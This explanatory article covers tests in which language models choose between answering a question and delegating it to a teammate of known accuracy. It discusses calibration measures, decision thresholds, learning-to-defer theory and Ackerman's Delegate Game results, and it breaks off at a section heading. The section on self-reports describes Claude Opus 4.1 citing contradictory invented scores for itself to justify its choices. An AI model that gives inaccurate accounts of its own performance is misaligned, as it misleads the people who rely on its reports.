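# Answer or delegate: how AI models choose between their own answer and a teammate of known accuracy

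## What a delegate-or-answer task is

A delegate-or-answer task is a test in which an AI model must either answer a question or pass it to a teammate, which may be a person, another model or a tool. The experimenter tells or shows the model how accurate the teammate is, then scores the answer from whichever of the two the model chose. Researchers mostly run the test on large language models, which are programs trained on a vast body of text to continue a passage piece by piece. They want to know whether a model passes on the questions it would get wrong or only passes on more or fewer questions overall. Game theorists also use "delegation game" for a different subject, in which a principal appoints an agent to act on the principal's behalf.

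*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) includes a trial that shows all the parts of the task. The question was when the makers of the video game Terraria released the desktop patch that added sawmills. Grok 3, a language model from the company xAI, was shown a list of 50 earlier questions, 5 of which the teammate had answered correctly. It could write an answer, or write the letter T to hand the question to the teammate. A correct answer from either would add one point to the team's total, and the aim was to make that total as high as possible. Grok 3 wrote T, then added, without being asked, that it had little confidence in the teammate and would itself have said May 16, 2011.

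Ackerman had earlier asked Grok 3 the same question without offering a teammate. It gave the same date, with an average probability of 0.74 on the pieces of text in the answer. Delegating looks like a poor choice whether or not the date is right, because a teammate who is right one time in ten is worth choosing only when the model's own chance of being right is below 10%.

### What the designer has to fix

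A designer can convey the teammate's accuracy to the model with a number ("your teammate gets 70% of these questions right"), a description ("your teammate is an organic chemist"), or a track record, as in the Terraria trial. Given a number, the model only has to compare it with its own chance of being right. Given a track record, the model must first estimate the teammate's accuracy from the marks, so a bad choice may come from bad counting. The record is also only a sample, so 20 right out of 50 is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between roughly 28% and 54%. In Ackerman's standard version, the model sees its own earlier answers without marks, and the teammate's marks without the answers. A variant also shows the model its own marks, so it can estimate its average ability from them.

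Ackerman's teammate is simulated, so the experimenter can set its accuracy. *MetaCogAgent* (2026) describes a system whose teammates are working agents, one built for reasoning, one for retrieving information and one for writing code. The agents delegated 218 of 700 tasks. Real teammates are better at some things than at others, so a single accuracy figure doesn't describe them well, and the model also has to choose which one to ask.

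Delegating may carry no penalty, as was the case for Grok 3, or the designer may require points, money or time for it. Ackerman also tried a game with no teammate, in which a right answer earned a point, a wrong answer lost a point and passing didn't change the score.

In the usual one-step format, the model's first output is either an answer or a letter that means "delegate". A model might therefore answer only because one candidate answer is a more likely output than the delegation letter, without having assessed anything. To address this, Ackerman built a two-step version in which the model first outputs only its decision, then sees the question again if it has chosen to answer. The models selected for this check still tended to delegate on questions where they had earlier been uncertain, though the effect was smaller.

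Finally, the designer needs to know what the model could have done alone. A baseline test gives it the same questions beforehand with no option to delegate. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right in the baseline test and later delegates 40. If it delegates the 40 it would have missed, it answers the remaining 60 correctly. If it picks 40 at random, it gets about 36 of the remaining 60 right. The delegation rate is 40% in both cases, so the designer needs the baseline results to distinguish them. The baseline is an imperfect measure, however, because models do not always repeat their answers. Ackerman found that nearly 30% of the answers models chose to give in the game differed from their baseline answers.

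### Calibration, discrimination, token probability and entropy

Calibration and discrimination are two separate measures of how well a model judges its own answers. Calibration is how closely the model's confidence matches its actual rate of correct answers. If a calibrated model reports 80% confidence on each of a hundred questions, it gets about 80 of them right. Discrimination is how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a survey by Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), draws the same distinction but calls discrimination "sensitivity".

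In a hypothetical example, two models each get 60 of 100 questions right, and a teammate gets 70% right on any kind of question. Model A reports 60% confidence every time, so it is perfectly calibrated but does not discriminate between its right and wrong answers. Model B reports 95% on the 60 questions it gets right and 85% on the 40 it gets wrong, so it discriminates perfectly but is very overconfident. If both delegate whenever their confidence is below 70%, Model A delegates everything and its team scores 70, while Model B delegates nothing and its team scores 60. Rescaling Model B's confidence to match its accuracy would make it keep the 60 questions it gets right and delegate the other 40. The teammate would get 28 of those right, bringing the team's score to 88. Rescaling can't do the same for Model A, because its confidence is the same on every question and so gives no information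 about which ones to delegate.

Researchers usually measure calibration with the expected calibration error, which is zero when calibration is perfect. They sort answers into bands of similar confidence, take the gap in each band between average confidence and the share correct, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its band. For discrimination they use the AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) report a calibration error of 0.12 and an AUROC of 0.71 for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They call that reasonably well calibrated, though the wrong answer still ranks above the right one in nearly three pairs out of ten.

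Liu and colleagues describe a refinement from psychology that divides the sensitivity of confidence (meta-d′) by ability at the task (d′), with both measured on the same scale. A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the information that went into the answers, and a lower ratio means that some of that information was lost. Dividing by d′ keeps a strong performer from looking self-aware merely because it found the questions easy.

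Confidence need not come from what a model reports in words. A language model writes in tokens (words or parts of words), and at each step it assigns every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question it might give A 0.70 and B, C and D 0.10 each. The token probability of its answer is then 0.70. Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over all the options:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

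The entropy here is 1.36 bits. It would be 0 if A had all the probability and 2 bits if each letter had a quarter. Entropy can distinguish cases with the same top probability. For example, a model could split its probability evenly between A and B, or give A a half and share the rest equally among the other three letters. The top probability is 0.5 in both cases, but the entropy is 1 bit in the first and 1.79 bits in the second.

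These figures give the model's probability of being right only if the model is calibrated. The model can't look them up while it chooses, because they come out of its final layer. Ackerman treats them as a stand-in for some earlier internal signal that might shape both the answer and the decision to delegate. Many companies do not release them, and entropy is hard to define for free-form answers. A model that reasons at length before replying also tends to show very low entropy on any question, because it has settled on an answer by the time it writes the final letter.

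### Why researchers prefer a choice to a confidence report

Asking a model how sure it is would be much simpler, but its answer may be unreliable because it has read many people describing how sure they are and can produce a fitting remark. Ackerman calls language models "almost preternaturally ill-suited to trustworthy self reports" and gives an example. When the instructions did not insist on a one-letter reply, Claude Opus 4.1, a model from Anthropic, explained its choices by citing its own score on the 50 earlier questions, and it seemed to fit the number to the decision. It gave its score as 11 right in one explanation, 32 right in another and 32 wrong in a third, and in a fourth it wrote that it had no score for itself.

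Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, looked for the source of such talk in the training data. For each test question, they retrieved ten training passages that resembled the question and answer, and ten that resembled the request for a confidence figure and the reply. They then estimated which set had more influence on the model's stated confidence, based on the direction in which each passage would push the model during training. For OLMo2-13B, one of a family of models with public training data, the confidence passages had more influence more often, with a ratio of content wins to confidence wins of 0.78. For the smaller OLMo2-7B the ratio was 1.42, so the finding does not hold for language models in general. The ratios barely changed when the researchers left the stated figure out of the calculation. They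 take this as a sign of robustness, but it may equally mean that the method picks up the wording of the request more than the reason for any particular number.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a 2026 paper on Gemma 3 4B, reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) give near-maximum confidence on more than 90% of their answers, right or wrong, when asked for a percentage. The entropy of their tokens separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better than these percentages do.

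A model's stated confidence carries some information. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B assesses its answer as soon as the answer is complete, before it reports its confidence. When they copied the internal state from just after the answer in a low-confidence trial into the same position in a high-confidence one, the reported confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. The stored assessment also explained variation in reported confidence that token probabilities could not. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) provides further evidence that stated confidence is informative. In four models, it was worse than a calibrated, probability-based measure at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it independently helped predict when the model would decline to answer.

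The case for observing choices therefore depends on comparing them with stated confidence, as Ackerman did. The models with available token probabilities rated their confidence on the game's questions in eight bands, from under 5% to over 90%. In most cases, the ratings followed surface cues (visible features such as a question's length or topic) more closely than the delegation choices did, while the choices followed baseline entropy more closely. The teammate also seems to matter. In the game with passes and no teammate, decisions depended more on the model's estimate of how hard the question would be for a typical college-educated person. However, choices are also outputs of the trained model, which could have learned from text which questions people tend to delegate.

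### Opt-out tests on animals

Psychologists faced this difficulty first, when studying animals, which cannot report anything. In *Animal Metacognition*, Smith, Beran and colleagues (2009) describe the 1995 experiment that opened the field. A bottlenosed dolphin heard a tone and pressed one paddle if it was exactly 2,100 Hz and another if it was anywhere from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. A third response let him decline the trial and get an easier one. He declined most at tones about 14 Hz (an eighth of a semitone) below 2,100 Hz, where he could no longer tell the two classes apart. He swam fast to the paddles on easy trials but slowed and wavered on hard ones.

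The animal may have declined because he knew that he did not know, or he may simply have learned to avoid certain sounds. Tones just under 2,100 Hz had brought him mostly penalties, in the form of enforced waits, while declining brought an easy trial. If he had learned to avoid those tones, he was responding to an audible sign of difficulty without monitoring his own mind.

*Rhesus monkeys know when they remember* (Hampton, 2001) used a task without such a mark. A monkey saw a picture, waited, and then had to pick it out from among others. The task reused the same few pictures, so no picture signalled a hard trial and only the monkey's memory varied. On some trials, the monkey could skip the test for a less preferred food. *Are there Metacognitivists in the Fox Hole?*, a later study of an Arctic fox, summarises the result: monkeys skipped more often after long delays. *Towards a comparative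 science of emotion* highlights that they were also more often correct on tests they chose to take than on tests they had to take. Like the baseline test for a language model, the forced tests measure accuracy when the subject has to answer.

An animal can notice a long delay, so other experimenters ran trials in which the monkey saw no picture to remember. The monkeys tended to decline those trials too, according to the review *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*. Committed critics reply that a faint memory is just an internal stimulus. Smith and colleagues answer that calling everything a stimulus would also reduce human self-knowledge to conditioning.

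A language model might decide whether to delegate based on a question's length, share of digits and symbols, topic, or reputation for being hard, rather than by assessing its own ability. Ackerman controls for these cues and for the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer, and counts only the remaining link between baseline performance and delegation as evidence of self-assessment. Ackerman acknowledges that an unmeasured cue could still explain some of that link.

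## Which choice is best, and what the score rewards

Suppose the team earns one point for a right answer from either party and loses no points by delegating. The team can expect p points if the model answers, where p is the model's probability of getting that question right, and t points if it delegates, where t is the teammate's accuracy. So the model should answer when p is above t and delegate when p is below t. When they are equal, the choice makes no difference.

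If a model has a 0.9 chance of answering each of four easy questions correctly, a 0.5 chance on each of three middling ones and a 0.2 chance on each of three hard ones, it can expect 3.6 + 1.5 + 0.6 = 5.7 right answers working alone, or 57%. With a teammate who is right 60% of the time, it should keep the four easy questions and delegate the other six, which raises the expected score to 3.6 + 3.6 = 7.2 right answers, or 72%. A model that can't tell the ten questions apart does best by delegating all of them, for an expected 60%. If it delegates six at random instead, it has the same delegation rate as a model that follows the rule, but the team can expect only 58.8%.

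Even a model that follows the rule perfectly will delegate some questions it would have answered correctly, about two of the six in this example. Only a model that knew in advance which of its answers would be right could avoid this, and it would bring the team to about 83%. A weak link between baseline errors and delegation may therefore mean that the model has only coarse information about its chances of being right, not that it ignores that information.

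### Choosing a teammate who makes the test informative

The value of telling the questions apart depends heavily on the teammate. For the same ten questions, the expected results are:

| Teammate's accuracy | Questions to delegate | Team accuracy under the rule | Best without discrimination | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | none | 57% | 57% | 0 |
| 40% | three hard | 63% | 57% | 6 |
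| 57% | three hard, three middling | 70.2% | 57% | 13.2 |
| 60% | three hard, three middling | 72% | 60% | 12 |
| 80% | three hard, three middling | 84% | 80% | 4 |
| 95% | all ten | 95% | 95% | 0 |

A teammate with 95% accuracy is better than the model on all ten questions, so the model should delegate every one. With a 10% teammate, the model should answer every question itself. In both cases, a model that knows its chances exactly can make the same choices and get the same score as one that knows nothing about them, so neither case can show whether the model knows which questions it would get wrong. That knowledge raises the score most when the teammate is about as accurate as the model is on average, so a designer who wants to measure discrimination should aim for that level or try several.

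A wrong choice lowers the team's expected score by the difference between p and t. With the 60% teammate, answering a middling question loses 0.1 points on average, while answering a hard one loses 0.4. A model could answer all three middling questions and the team's expected accuracy would still be 69%. Team accuracy is therefore an insensitive measure of choices near the threshold, where the decision is hardest but a mistake has the least effect.

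Ackerman builds a measure of delegation bias from these differences, using the token probability of the baseline answer as p. It adds up the losses on questions the model answered but should have delegated, subtracts the losses on questions it delegated but should have answered, and divides by the total loss. The result is +1 if all the loss comes from answering and −1 if it all comes from delegating. Suppose a model answers the three middling questions and delegates one of the easy ones. It loses 0.3 points from each kind of mistake, so its bias is zero even though its poor choices lower team accuracy from 72% to 66%.

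For models that don't release token probabilities, Ackerman uses their right and wrong baseline answers instead, and warns that this version of the score mixes bias with calibration. The score is t times the rate of unwise answers, minus (1 − t) times the rate of unnecessary delegations. If both rates are shares of all ten questions, a model that followed the rule perfectly would score about −0.06, which looks like a slight reluctance to answer.

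Raw team accuracy also gives a model with more knowledge a higher score even if it chooses no better. Ackerman therefore compares the team with whichever of the two parties is more accurate alone. Beating that benchmark requires some discrimination, but a model can discriminate and still fall short of it. Suppose a model with the 80% teammate keeps two easy questions and one middling one. The team's expected accuracy is 79%, below the 80% from delegating everything. But keeping three questions at random would give only 73.1%, so the model chose much better than chance. Comparing the team's accuracy with that of random choices at the same delegation rate is a better test of whether a model picks the right questions.

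### When errors and delegation have a price

Delegating usually takes somebody's time, and a wrong answer may do more harm than the loss of a point. Let c_w be the cost of a wrong answer, whoever gives it, and c_l the cost of delegating once. Answering then has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_w, while delegating has an expected cost of (1 − t)c_w + c_l. Answering is cheaper when

p > t − c_l/c_w

Suppose a wrong answer costs $10 and delegating costs $2. With the 60% teammate, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4, so the model should now answer the middling questions too. Answering one costs $5 on average, while delegating it costs $6. The expected total for all ten questions is $37, compared with $40 under the policy that was best when delegating was free, but team accuracy drops from 72% to 69%. If an experimenter charges for delegation but ranks models by accuracy, the models that took the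 charge into account will rank lower. If the charge rises to $6 or more, the threshold reaches zero and the model should never delegate.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, analyse an agent that either acts on its own prediction or escalates the decision to a human. They define the correct prediction as the one that matches the human's own preference, so the human is always right. Setting t to 1 in the formula above gives their threshold:

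τ* = 1 − c_l/c_w

If the penalty for a wrong action is four times the penalty for an escalation, the agent should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. If the human is right 90% of the time, the general formula lowers that threshold to 65%, and an agent that still used 75% would escalate too often.

They prove two theorems about this threshold. The first is that if the agent's estimate of its chance of being right equals its true chance on each question, τ* is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. This result requires questions with estimates close to τ* on both sides. On the ten questions above, for example, any threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 leads to the same choices. The result also requires more than calibration in the usual sense, because a calibrated model's estimate can still be wrong for almost every individual question.

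The other theorem describes how miscalibration affects expected cost. If every estimate is off by the same amount μ, the agent believes its chance is p + μ. Comparing this with τ* is equivalent to comparing its true chance p with τ* − μ, so an overconfident agent acts too often and an underconfident one escalates too often. In both cases, expected cost rises with the size of μ. In the proof, raising the effective threshold τ slightly switches some questions with a chance of about τ from action to escalation, which changes the cost of each by c_l − (1 − τ)c_w. This change is negative below τ* and positive above it, so moving the threshold away from τ* in either direction raises expected cost.

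Small errors, however, add little to the average penalty. Suppose the agent's true chances of being right are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with c_w = 4 and c_l = 1. The best policy has an average penalty of 0.875 per question. A bias of 0.1 adds 0.02 to that, and a bias of 0.2 adds 0.08. Doubling the bias quadruples the extra penalty because the agent makes twice as many wrong choices, and each adds twice as much on average.

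A uniform bias is also easy to correct once it has been measured, because moving the threshold by μ cancels it. No single shift can correct an agent that overestimates its chances on some questions and underestimates them on others. The theorem doesn't cover that case, which matters most for whether a model delegates the right questions.

The same scheme applies to the game with a pass option and no teammate. A wrong answer loses as much as a right one earns, so answering is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, which is positive when p is above 0.5. A wrong answer scores 2 points less than a right one, and a pass scores 1 point less, so the scheme gives the same threshold, 1 − ½ = 0.5. Without a penalty for wrong answers, the threshold would be zero and passing would never help.

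### When the teammate's average misleads

So far the teammate has been equally accurate on every question. Suppose instead that the 60% teammate gets 90% right on the model's four easy questions and 40% on the other six, which still averages 60%. A model that relies on the stated 60% answers the easy questions itself and delegates the rest, which yields 3.6 + 2.4 = 6 right answers, or 60%. Delegating everything would yield the same score. The best policy, which yields 63%, is to delegate only the three hard questions, where the teammate's 40% beats the model's 20%, and to answer the middling ones. It makes no difference who answers the easy ones.

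A teammate with the opposite pattern is much more useful. One who gets 40% right on the easy questions and about 73% on the others also averages 60%, but following the stated number brings the team to 80%. The same description of the teammate and the same choices can therefore produce a team accuracy of 60%, 72% or 80%, depending on how much the teammate knows that the model doesn't.

The full rule compares the model's chance of answering the question at hand correctly with the teammate's. If an experimenter simulates the teammate by drawing right and wrong answers at random, its chance on each question equals its average accuracy, and the simple rule holds. People and working AI systems rarely have the same chance on every question. A model might reasonably assume that a question it finds obscure will also be obscure to its teammate, and keep some hard questions for that reason. This could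 be good judgement with a real teammate, but with a simulated one it loses points and looks in the data like a failure to recognise hard questions.

Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give a medical example. A program that screens for melanoma, a skin cancer, is poor at detecting the unpigmented kind and learns to pass those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the program should make the prediction itself despite its uncertainty. The same reasoning applies to fairness. If a judge is inaccurate or biased about some group of defendants, a less biased model should pass fewer of that group's cases to the judge.

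### From the reject option to learning to defer

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) traces this choice to a 1970 study by Chow of programs that sort inputs into classes and may refuse to classify some of them. Refusing more inputs reduces errors on the rest but leaves more of them unclassified. In the standard version of this "reject option", an error carries a penalty of 1 and each refusal carries a fixed penalty c, so the program should classify an input only if its confidence is at least 1 − c. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's threshold is the same rule with the error penalty written as a separate term.

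A fixed penalty for refusal leaves out whoever handles the refused cases. Madras and colleagues included that decision-maker in the calculation and called their method "learning to defer". They train their program to reduce the whole system's errors, so the penalty for refusing a case is the decision-maker's loss on that case. They prove that the reject option is the special case in which this loss is the same on every example. A decision-maker who is never wrong meets that condition, and so does a simulated teammate with the same chance of being right on every question, if the calculation uses expected losses.

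Mozannar and Sontag prove the question-by-question rule for a classifier and an expert. The classifier should defer when its best answer is no more likely to be right than the expert's answer to that input. They also show how to train a program to do this. The program has one output for each possible answer and one for deferring, and training rewards the deferring output whenever the expert was right. With ideal training, the outputs are proportional to the probabilities that the rule compares. If the best answer has a 0.5 chance of being right and the expert has a 0.6 chance, the program gives 0.31 to that answer and 0.375 to deferring, so it defers.

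This bears on the worry about one-step tests, in which the letter for delegating competes with the letters for the answers. Mozannar and Sontag's program reaches the right decision through such a competition because training ties the strength of the deferral output to the expert's record. A language model that is told about a new teammate in a prompt has had no such training for that teammate, so its delegation letter may be likely or unlikely for reasons unrelated to the teammate's accuracy.

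An engineer could instead train the classifier alone, separately estimate the expert's chance of being right, and defer to whichever is more confident. Mozannar and Sontag accept that this is right in principle but show that it can waste a simple classifier's limited capacity. In their example, the expert is perfect on the larger of two groups of cases. A classifier trained alone uses one boundary for both groups and fits neither. Training it together with the deferral rule lets it specialise in the smaller group and leave the larger one to the expert. This benefit isn't available in a delegate-or-answer task, because the model's knowledge is already fixed and only its choice to answer or delegate can change.

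With several teammates, the model should compare its own probability of being correct with the highest of theirs, after subtracting any difference in cost. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that several methods for training a program to do this, which extend Mozannar and Sontag's, lack a guarantee called realizable H-consistency. Roughly, this means that training may not find a way to divide the work without errors, even if the kind of program in use could do so.

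### Inferring p from the point where the model switches

An experimenter can't observe p directly but can vary t. Suppose a model gets the same question with teammates whose accuracy ranges from 10% to 90% in steps of 10 points. If it follows the rule, it answers when t is below p and delegates when t is above p. So if it answers when t is 50% and delegates when t is 60%, its p is between 50% and 60%.

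Economists use this method to find out what people believe. *Explaining the BDM—or any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) presents it as a list of 100 choices. Each is between $20 if some event happens and a stated chance of $20, which rises from 1% to 100% down the list. The person names the row where they would switch to the stated chance, then the experimenter draws a row at random and pays out what the person chose there. People do best by answering honestly. Suppose someone believes the event has a 50% chance but claims 70%. If the draw lands on row 60, they get the bet on the event, which they think has a 50% chance of paying $20, when they could have had a 60% chance.

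Healy credits Grether with first using the method to elicit beliefs, in 1981, and Karni with analysing it formally in 2009. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli call it the matching probabilities method in *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* (2022). They think Smith invented it in 1961 and Ducharme and Donnell first ran it in 1973.

The method works for cautious and reckless people alike because both options lead to the same two outcomes, $20 or nothing. If u is the value a person places on an outcome, the expected value of betting on the event minus that of taking the stated chance is

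(p − t) × (u($20) − u($0))

Anyone who prefers $20 to nothing will choose the option with the higher probability of winning it, however much they dislike risk. *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013) describes paying people in chances of a prize as a general way to get honest opinions when their attitude to risk is unknown. A delegate-or-answer task with free delegation has the same form, since the team either gets the point or doesn't.

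The pass game lacks this property because it has three outcomes. If losing a point is twice as bad for the chooser as gaining one is good, the threshold for answering rises from one half to two thirds. A high rate of passing could then reflect caution about losing points as easily as doubt about the answer. Charging for delegation causes the same problem, because being wrong and charged is a different outcome from only being wrong.

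Healy's argument assumes only monotonicity, which means that people never choose a gamble that is worse for them whichever row comes up. But in an experiment by Brown and Healy, people did not report truthfully when they saw the whole list on one screen, though they did when each row appeared on its own screen in random order. An experimenter can easily reproduce the separate screens for a language model by putting each teammate accuracy in a fresh prompt, where the model can't see its other choices.

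The method also assumes that the chooser cares only about the prize. Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012), in *The Control Premium*, tested this with a choice much like the one in a delegate-or-answer task. Participants previewed quiz questions and estimated how likely they and a partner were to answer them correctly. They then chose between $20 if they got one question right and $20 if the partner got another right. People with accurate beliefs who cared only about money would have bet on themselves half the time, but the participants did so 59.9% of the time. Overconfidence accounted for 66% of the difference, and Owens and colleagues attribute the other 34% to a preference for controlling one's own payoff. They estimate that the average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of the choice's expected earnings to keep that control.

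The estimates in that study came from the matching method, which has the same weakness because it also asks people to choose between betting on themselves and betting on something else. Benoît and colleagues compared it with a version in which both bets depended on the person's own performance, on two different tasks. They conclude that under the ordinary method people reported beliefs about themselves 18% higher than their true ones. Owens and colleagues therefore probably underestimated the preference for control, since some of it would already have inflated the estimates they counted as overconfidence.

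A language model is instructed to make the team's total as high as possible, but it receives no money, and the points exist only as words in the prompt. In people, payment can make a large difference. Grether's *Financial Incentive Effects and Individual Decision-making* (1981) reports an experiment in which paying people or not often changed the kind of response they gave, not just its size. It is an open question whether an instruction affects a model the way money affects a person. Inferring p from a switch point requires assuming that the model follows only the instruction and treats the stated accuracy as true.

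Suppose training has left a model with a habit of answering, so that it delegates only when the teammate's advantage is more than 0.2. On the ten questions, it would switch at 0.7 for the middling ones and 0.4 for the hard ones, and it would never delegate the easy ones. These switch points all overstate p, and an experimenter who treated them as the model's confidence would call the model overconfident. But their order would still show which questions the model is less likely to get right. If the habit were stronger for some topics than for others, the order would be unreliable too.

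A teammate who is always right makes such a habit easier to detect, because the model can't be more likely to be right than the teammate. Ackerman found that some models were very reluctant to delegate even when the teammate's track record was perfect. A teammate with 50 right answers out of 50 could still have a true accuracy of about 93%, so a model could sensibly keep a question it was almost certain about, but not the questions it usually gets wrong.

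## Experiments in which the model sees the teammate's track record

The Terraria trial comes from the Delegate Game, the main experiment in which a model has to work out its teammate's accuracy from a track record. Ackerman described the game in two interim reports and then in a paper, released in September 2025 and later presented at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference. The measure of success changed twice over the three write-ups. Under the first measure, models seemed to know a good deal about which questions they would get wrong, but under the last they seem to know only a little.

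### How the game works

As in the Terraria trial, the prompt begins with 50 earlier questions, the model's baseline answers to them, and the teammate's marks. New questions from the same collection follow. Ackerman varies the simulated teammate's accuracy between runs, so a model that reads the record properly should delegate more to a strong teammate than to a weak one.

Ackerman used a track record, though a single percentage would convey the teammate's accuracy more directly, because it might make the model rely less on its training to judge which questions are hard. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about which questions people find hard, and they could delegate on that basis without assessing whether they can answer the question. The teammate's results give the model different evidence about difficulty.

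Ackerman used 447 questions from GPQA, a public collection of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, and 500 drawn at random from SimpleQA, a public collection of short factual questions on many topics. Ackerman also made a short-answer version of GPQA and a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, to separate the effect of subject from that of format. If a short answer didn't match the reference exactly, three language models from other developers judged it, and Ackerman dropped the question if they disagreed.

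Ackerman counts 17 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba, released between February 2024 and August 2025. The paper lists only 16 names, but two of Google's models ran both with and without a "thinking" mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering. In the baseline test, the models got between 30% and 75% right on the multiple-choice sets and between 9% and 42% on the short-answer sets, so every model had many questions worth answering itself and many worth delegating. Models sometimes declined to answer a short-answer question at baseline, usually saying they didn't know the answer. Ackerman excluded those questions and did not count the remarks as evidence of self-knowledge.

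### From accuracy on kept questions to correlation

Nine models played the first round with GPQA questions. The test compared each model's accuracy on the questions it chose to answer with its baseline accuracy on the whole set. Six models did significantly better on the questions they kept, typically by about 25 percentage points. Most models gained little or nothing on SimpleQA. The second interim report, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, found similar results with eleven models. Eight made above-chance gains on GPQA, and two did on SimpleQA.

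A gain of 25 points does not necessarily mean that the model delegates well, because the measure ignores the questions it delegates. In the ten-question example, a model that follows the rule with the 60% teammate keeps the four easy questions and gets 90% of them right, against 57% on the whole set, for a gain of 33 points. A model that keeps only one of the easy questions also gains 33 points, but the team's expected accuracy falls from 72% to 63%.

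The measure can also miss self-knowledge that a model has. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* traces the poor SimpleQA results to several causes. GPT-4o answered too many questions itself, while Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet delegated too many. DeepSeek's model too often gave a wrong answer in the game to a question it had got right at baseline. Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash delegated too much and also had trouble with changed answers. None of these faults shows that a model couldn't tell the questions it was likely to get right from the ones it was likely to get wrong.

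The second interim report therefore switched to a correlation that uses every question. Let a be the number of questions the model kept and had got right at baseline, b the number it kept and had got wrong, c the number it delegated and had got right, and d the number it delegated and had got wrong. The Matthews correlation coefficient is

φ = (ad − bc) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

The score is 1 if the model keeps exactly the questions it got right at baseline, and 0 if its choices are unrelated to its baseline results. The highest score was 0.32. Most models now scored significantly above zero on all the question sets, including those where they had gained no accuracy.

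A model that knows only its chances of being right cannot reach a φ of 1. In the ten-question example, a model that follows the rule perfectly can expect a = 3.6, b = 0.4, c = 2.1 and d = 3.9, which gives φ = 0.54. A score of 0.32 is considerably better relative to that ceiling than relative to 1. The example is invented, though, and a real model's ceiling depends on how its chances vary from question to question.

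*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* also claims that, if a model's confidence ranks its answers well, the coefficient depends only on how well the model uses that confidence. The example contradicts this. The model that keeps just one easy question estimates its chances exactly as well as the rule-follower does, but its coefficient is only 0.22. A strong delegation bias can therefore make a model appear poor at estimating its own abilities, even under the improved measure.

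The model may also be responding to surface cues, so the paper's main measure is a partial correlation, which removes the part of the link between choices and baseline results that such cues could explain. In effect, the analyst uses the cues alone to predict each choice and, separately, each baseline result, then correlates the errors of the two sets of predictions. For GPQA, Ackerman used the scientific field and human-rated difficulty as cues. For SimpleQA, the cues were the topic and the kind of answer requested. Both analyses also included the question's length, its share of characters that aren't letters and, for models with available token probabilities, the model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer.

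### How closely choices follow a model's own errors

With these controls, many models still showed a statistically significant link between baseline correctness and choice, but the strongest link was only about 0.3. Few models showed a link on all four question sets. Neither the type of question nor the answer format made a significant difference. This surprised Ackerman, because people seem to know at once whether they remember a fact but have to think before they know whether they can solve a problem.

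Ackerman reports that more recent models do better. The analysis orders the models roughly by overall capability, and the correlations rise significantly along that order on three of the four sets. On the fourth, the multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, the rise narrowly misses significance. The newer models in this sample are mostly also the stronger ones, so it is hard to tell whether recency or capability matters. Some differences fit neither explanation. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* finds that Claude models did better than their general ability would suggest and Gemini models did worse, while GPT-4.1 lagged behind the older GPT-4o. Both the report and the paper suggest that these differences may come from post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant.

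Correctness is a crude measure of what a model knows, because a model can guess correctly. If it is torn between two options on several questions, it will get about half of them right, and the correlation will count it as knowing those answers but not the others. For models with available token probabilities, Ackerman also correlated the choices with the entropy of the baseline answer, using the same controls. Most of these models showed a significant correlation on both multiple-choice sets, and the highest was close to 0.5. The correlations seemed weaker in thinking mode, but entropy hardly varied between questions in that mode, which makes a correlation hard to detect.

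The higher figure may come from the change of measure rather than from models using their confidence better than the first analysis suggested. In the ten-question example, a perfect rule-follower's choices correlate at 0.92 with its true chances of being right but only at 0.54 with whether its answers are right. The models' best results on the two measures, nearly 0.5 and about 0.3, are each a little over half of the corresponding ideal figure. This comparison is rough, because entropy is not the same as the true chance and the controls lower the attainable figure by an unknown amount.

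The confidence signal was also weak. Ackerman found that the baseline token probability separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.5 and 0.75. At 0.5, even a model that used the signal perfectly would delegate no better than chance.

All these results are harder to interpret because models sometimes answered a question differently in the game than at baseline, so the baseline doesn't always show what a model would do in the game. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know* suggests that the longer game prompt acts as noise, which changes a model's answer when it was already unsure. A fresh guess has about a 25% chance of being right on a four-option question but almost none on an open factual question, where the changes did the most harm. Models whose entropy was clearly lower on right answers than on wrong ones fared better when their answers changed. GPT-4.1 showed little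 such difference and tended to be either confidently wrong or hesitantly right.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the only model to raise team accuracy above the benchmark of the more accurate party working alone, by 5.4 points on GPQA and 8.6 on SimpleQA. These are respectable gains, given that perfect knowledge of one's chances adds 12 points with the 60% teammate in the ten-question example. Two successes among dozens of combinations of model and question set could be luck, but Sonnet 3.5 was also one of five models in the second interim report whose choices followed baseline correctness on all four sets after controls. The results for the other models were discouraging, with team accuracy substantially below the benchmark in the large majority of cases. In those cases, always using the party with the better average would have been more accurate than letting the model choose.

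### Cues that pointed the wrong way

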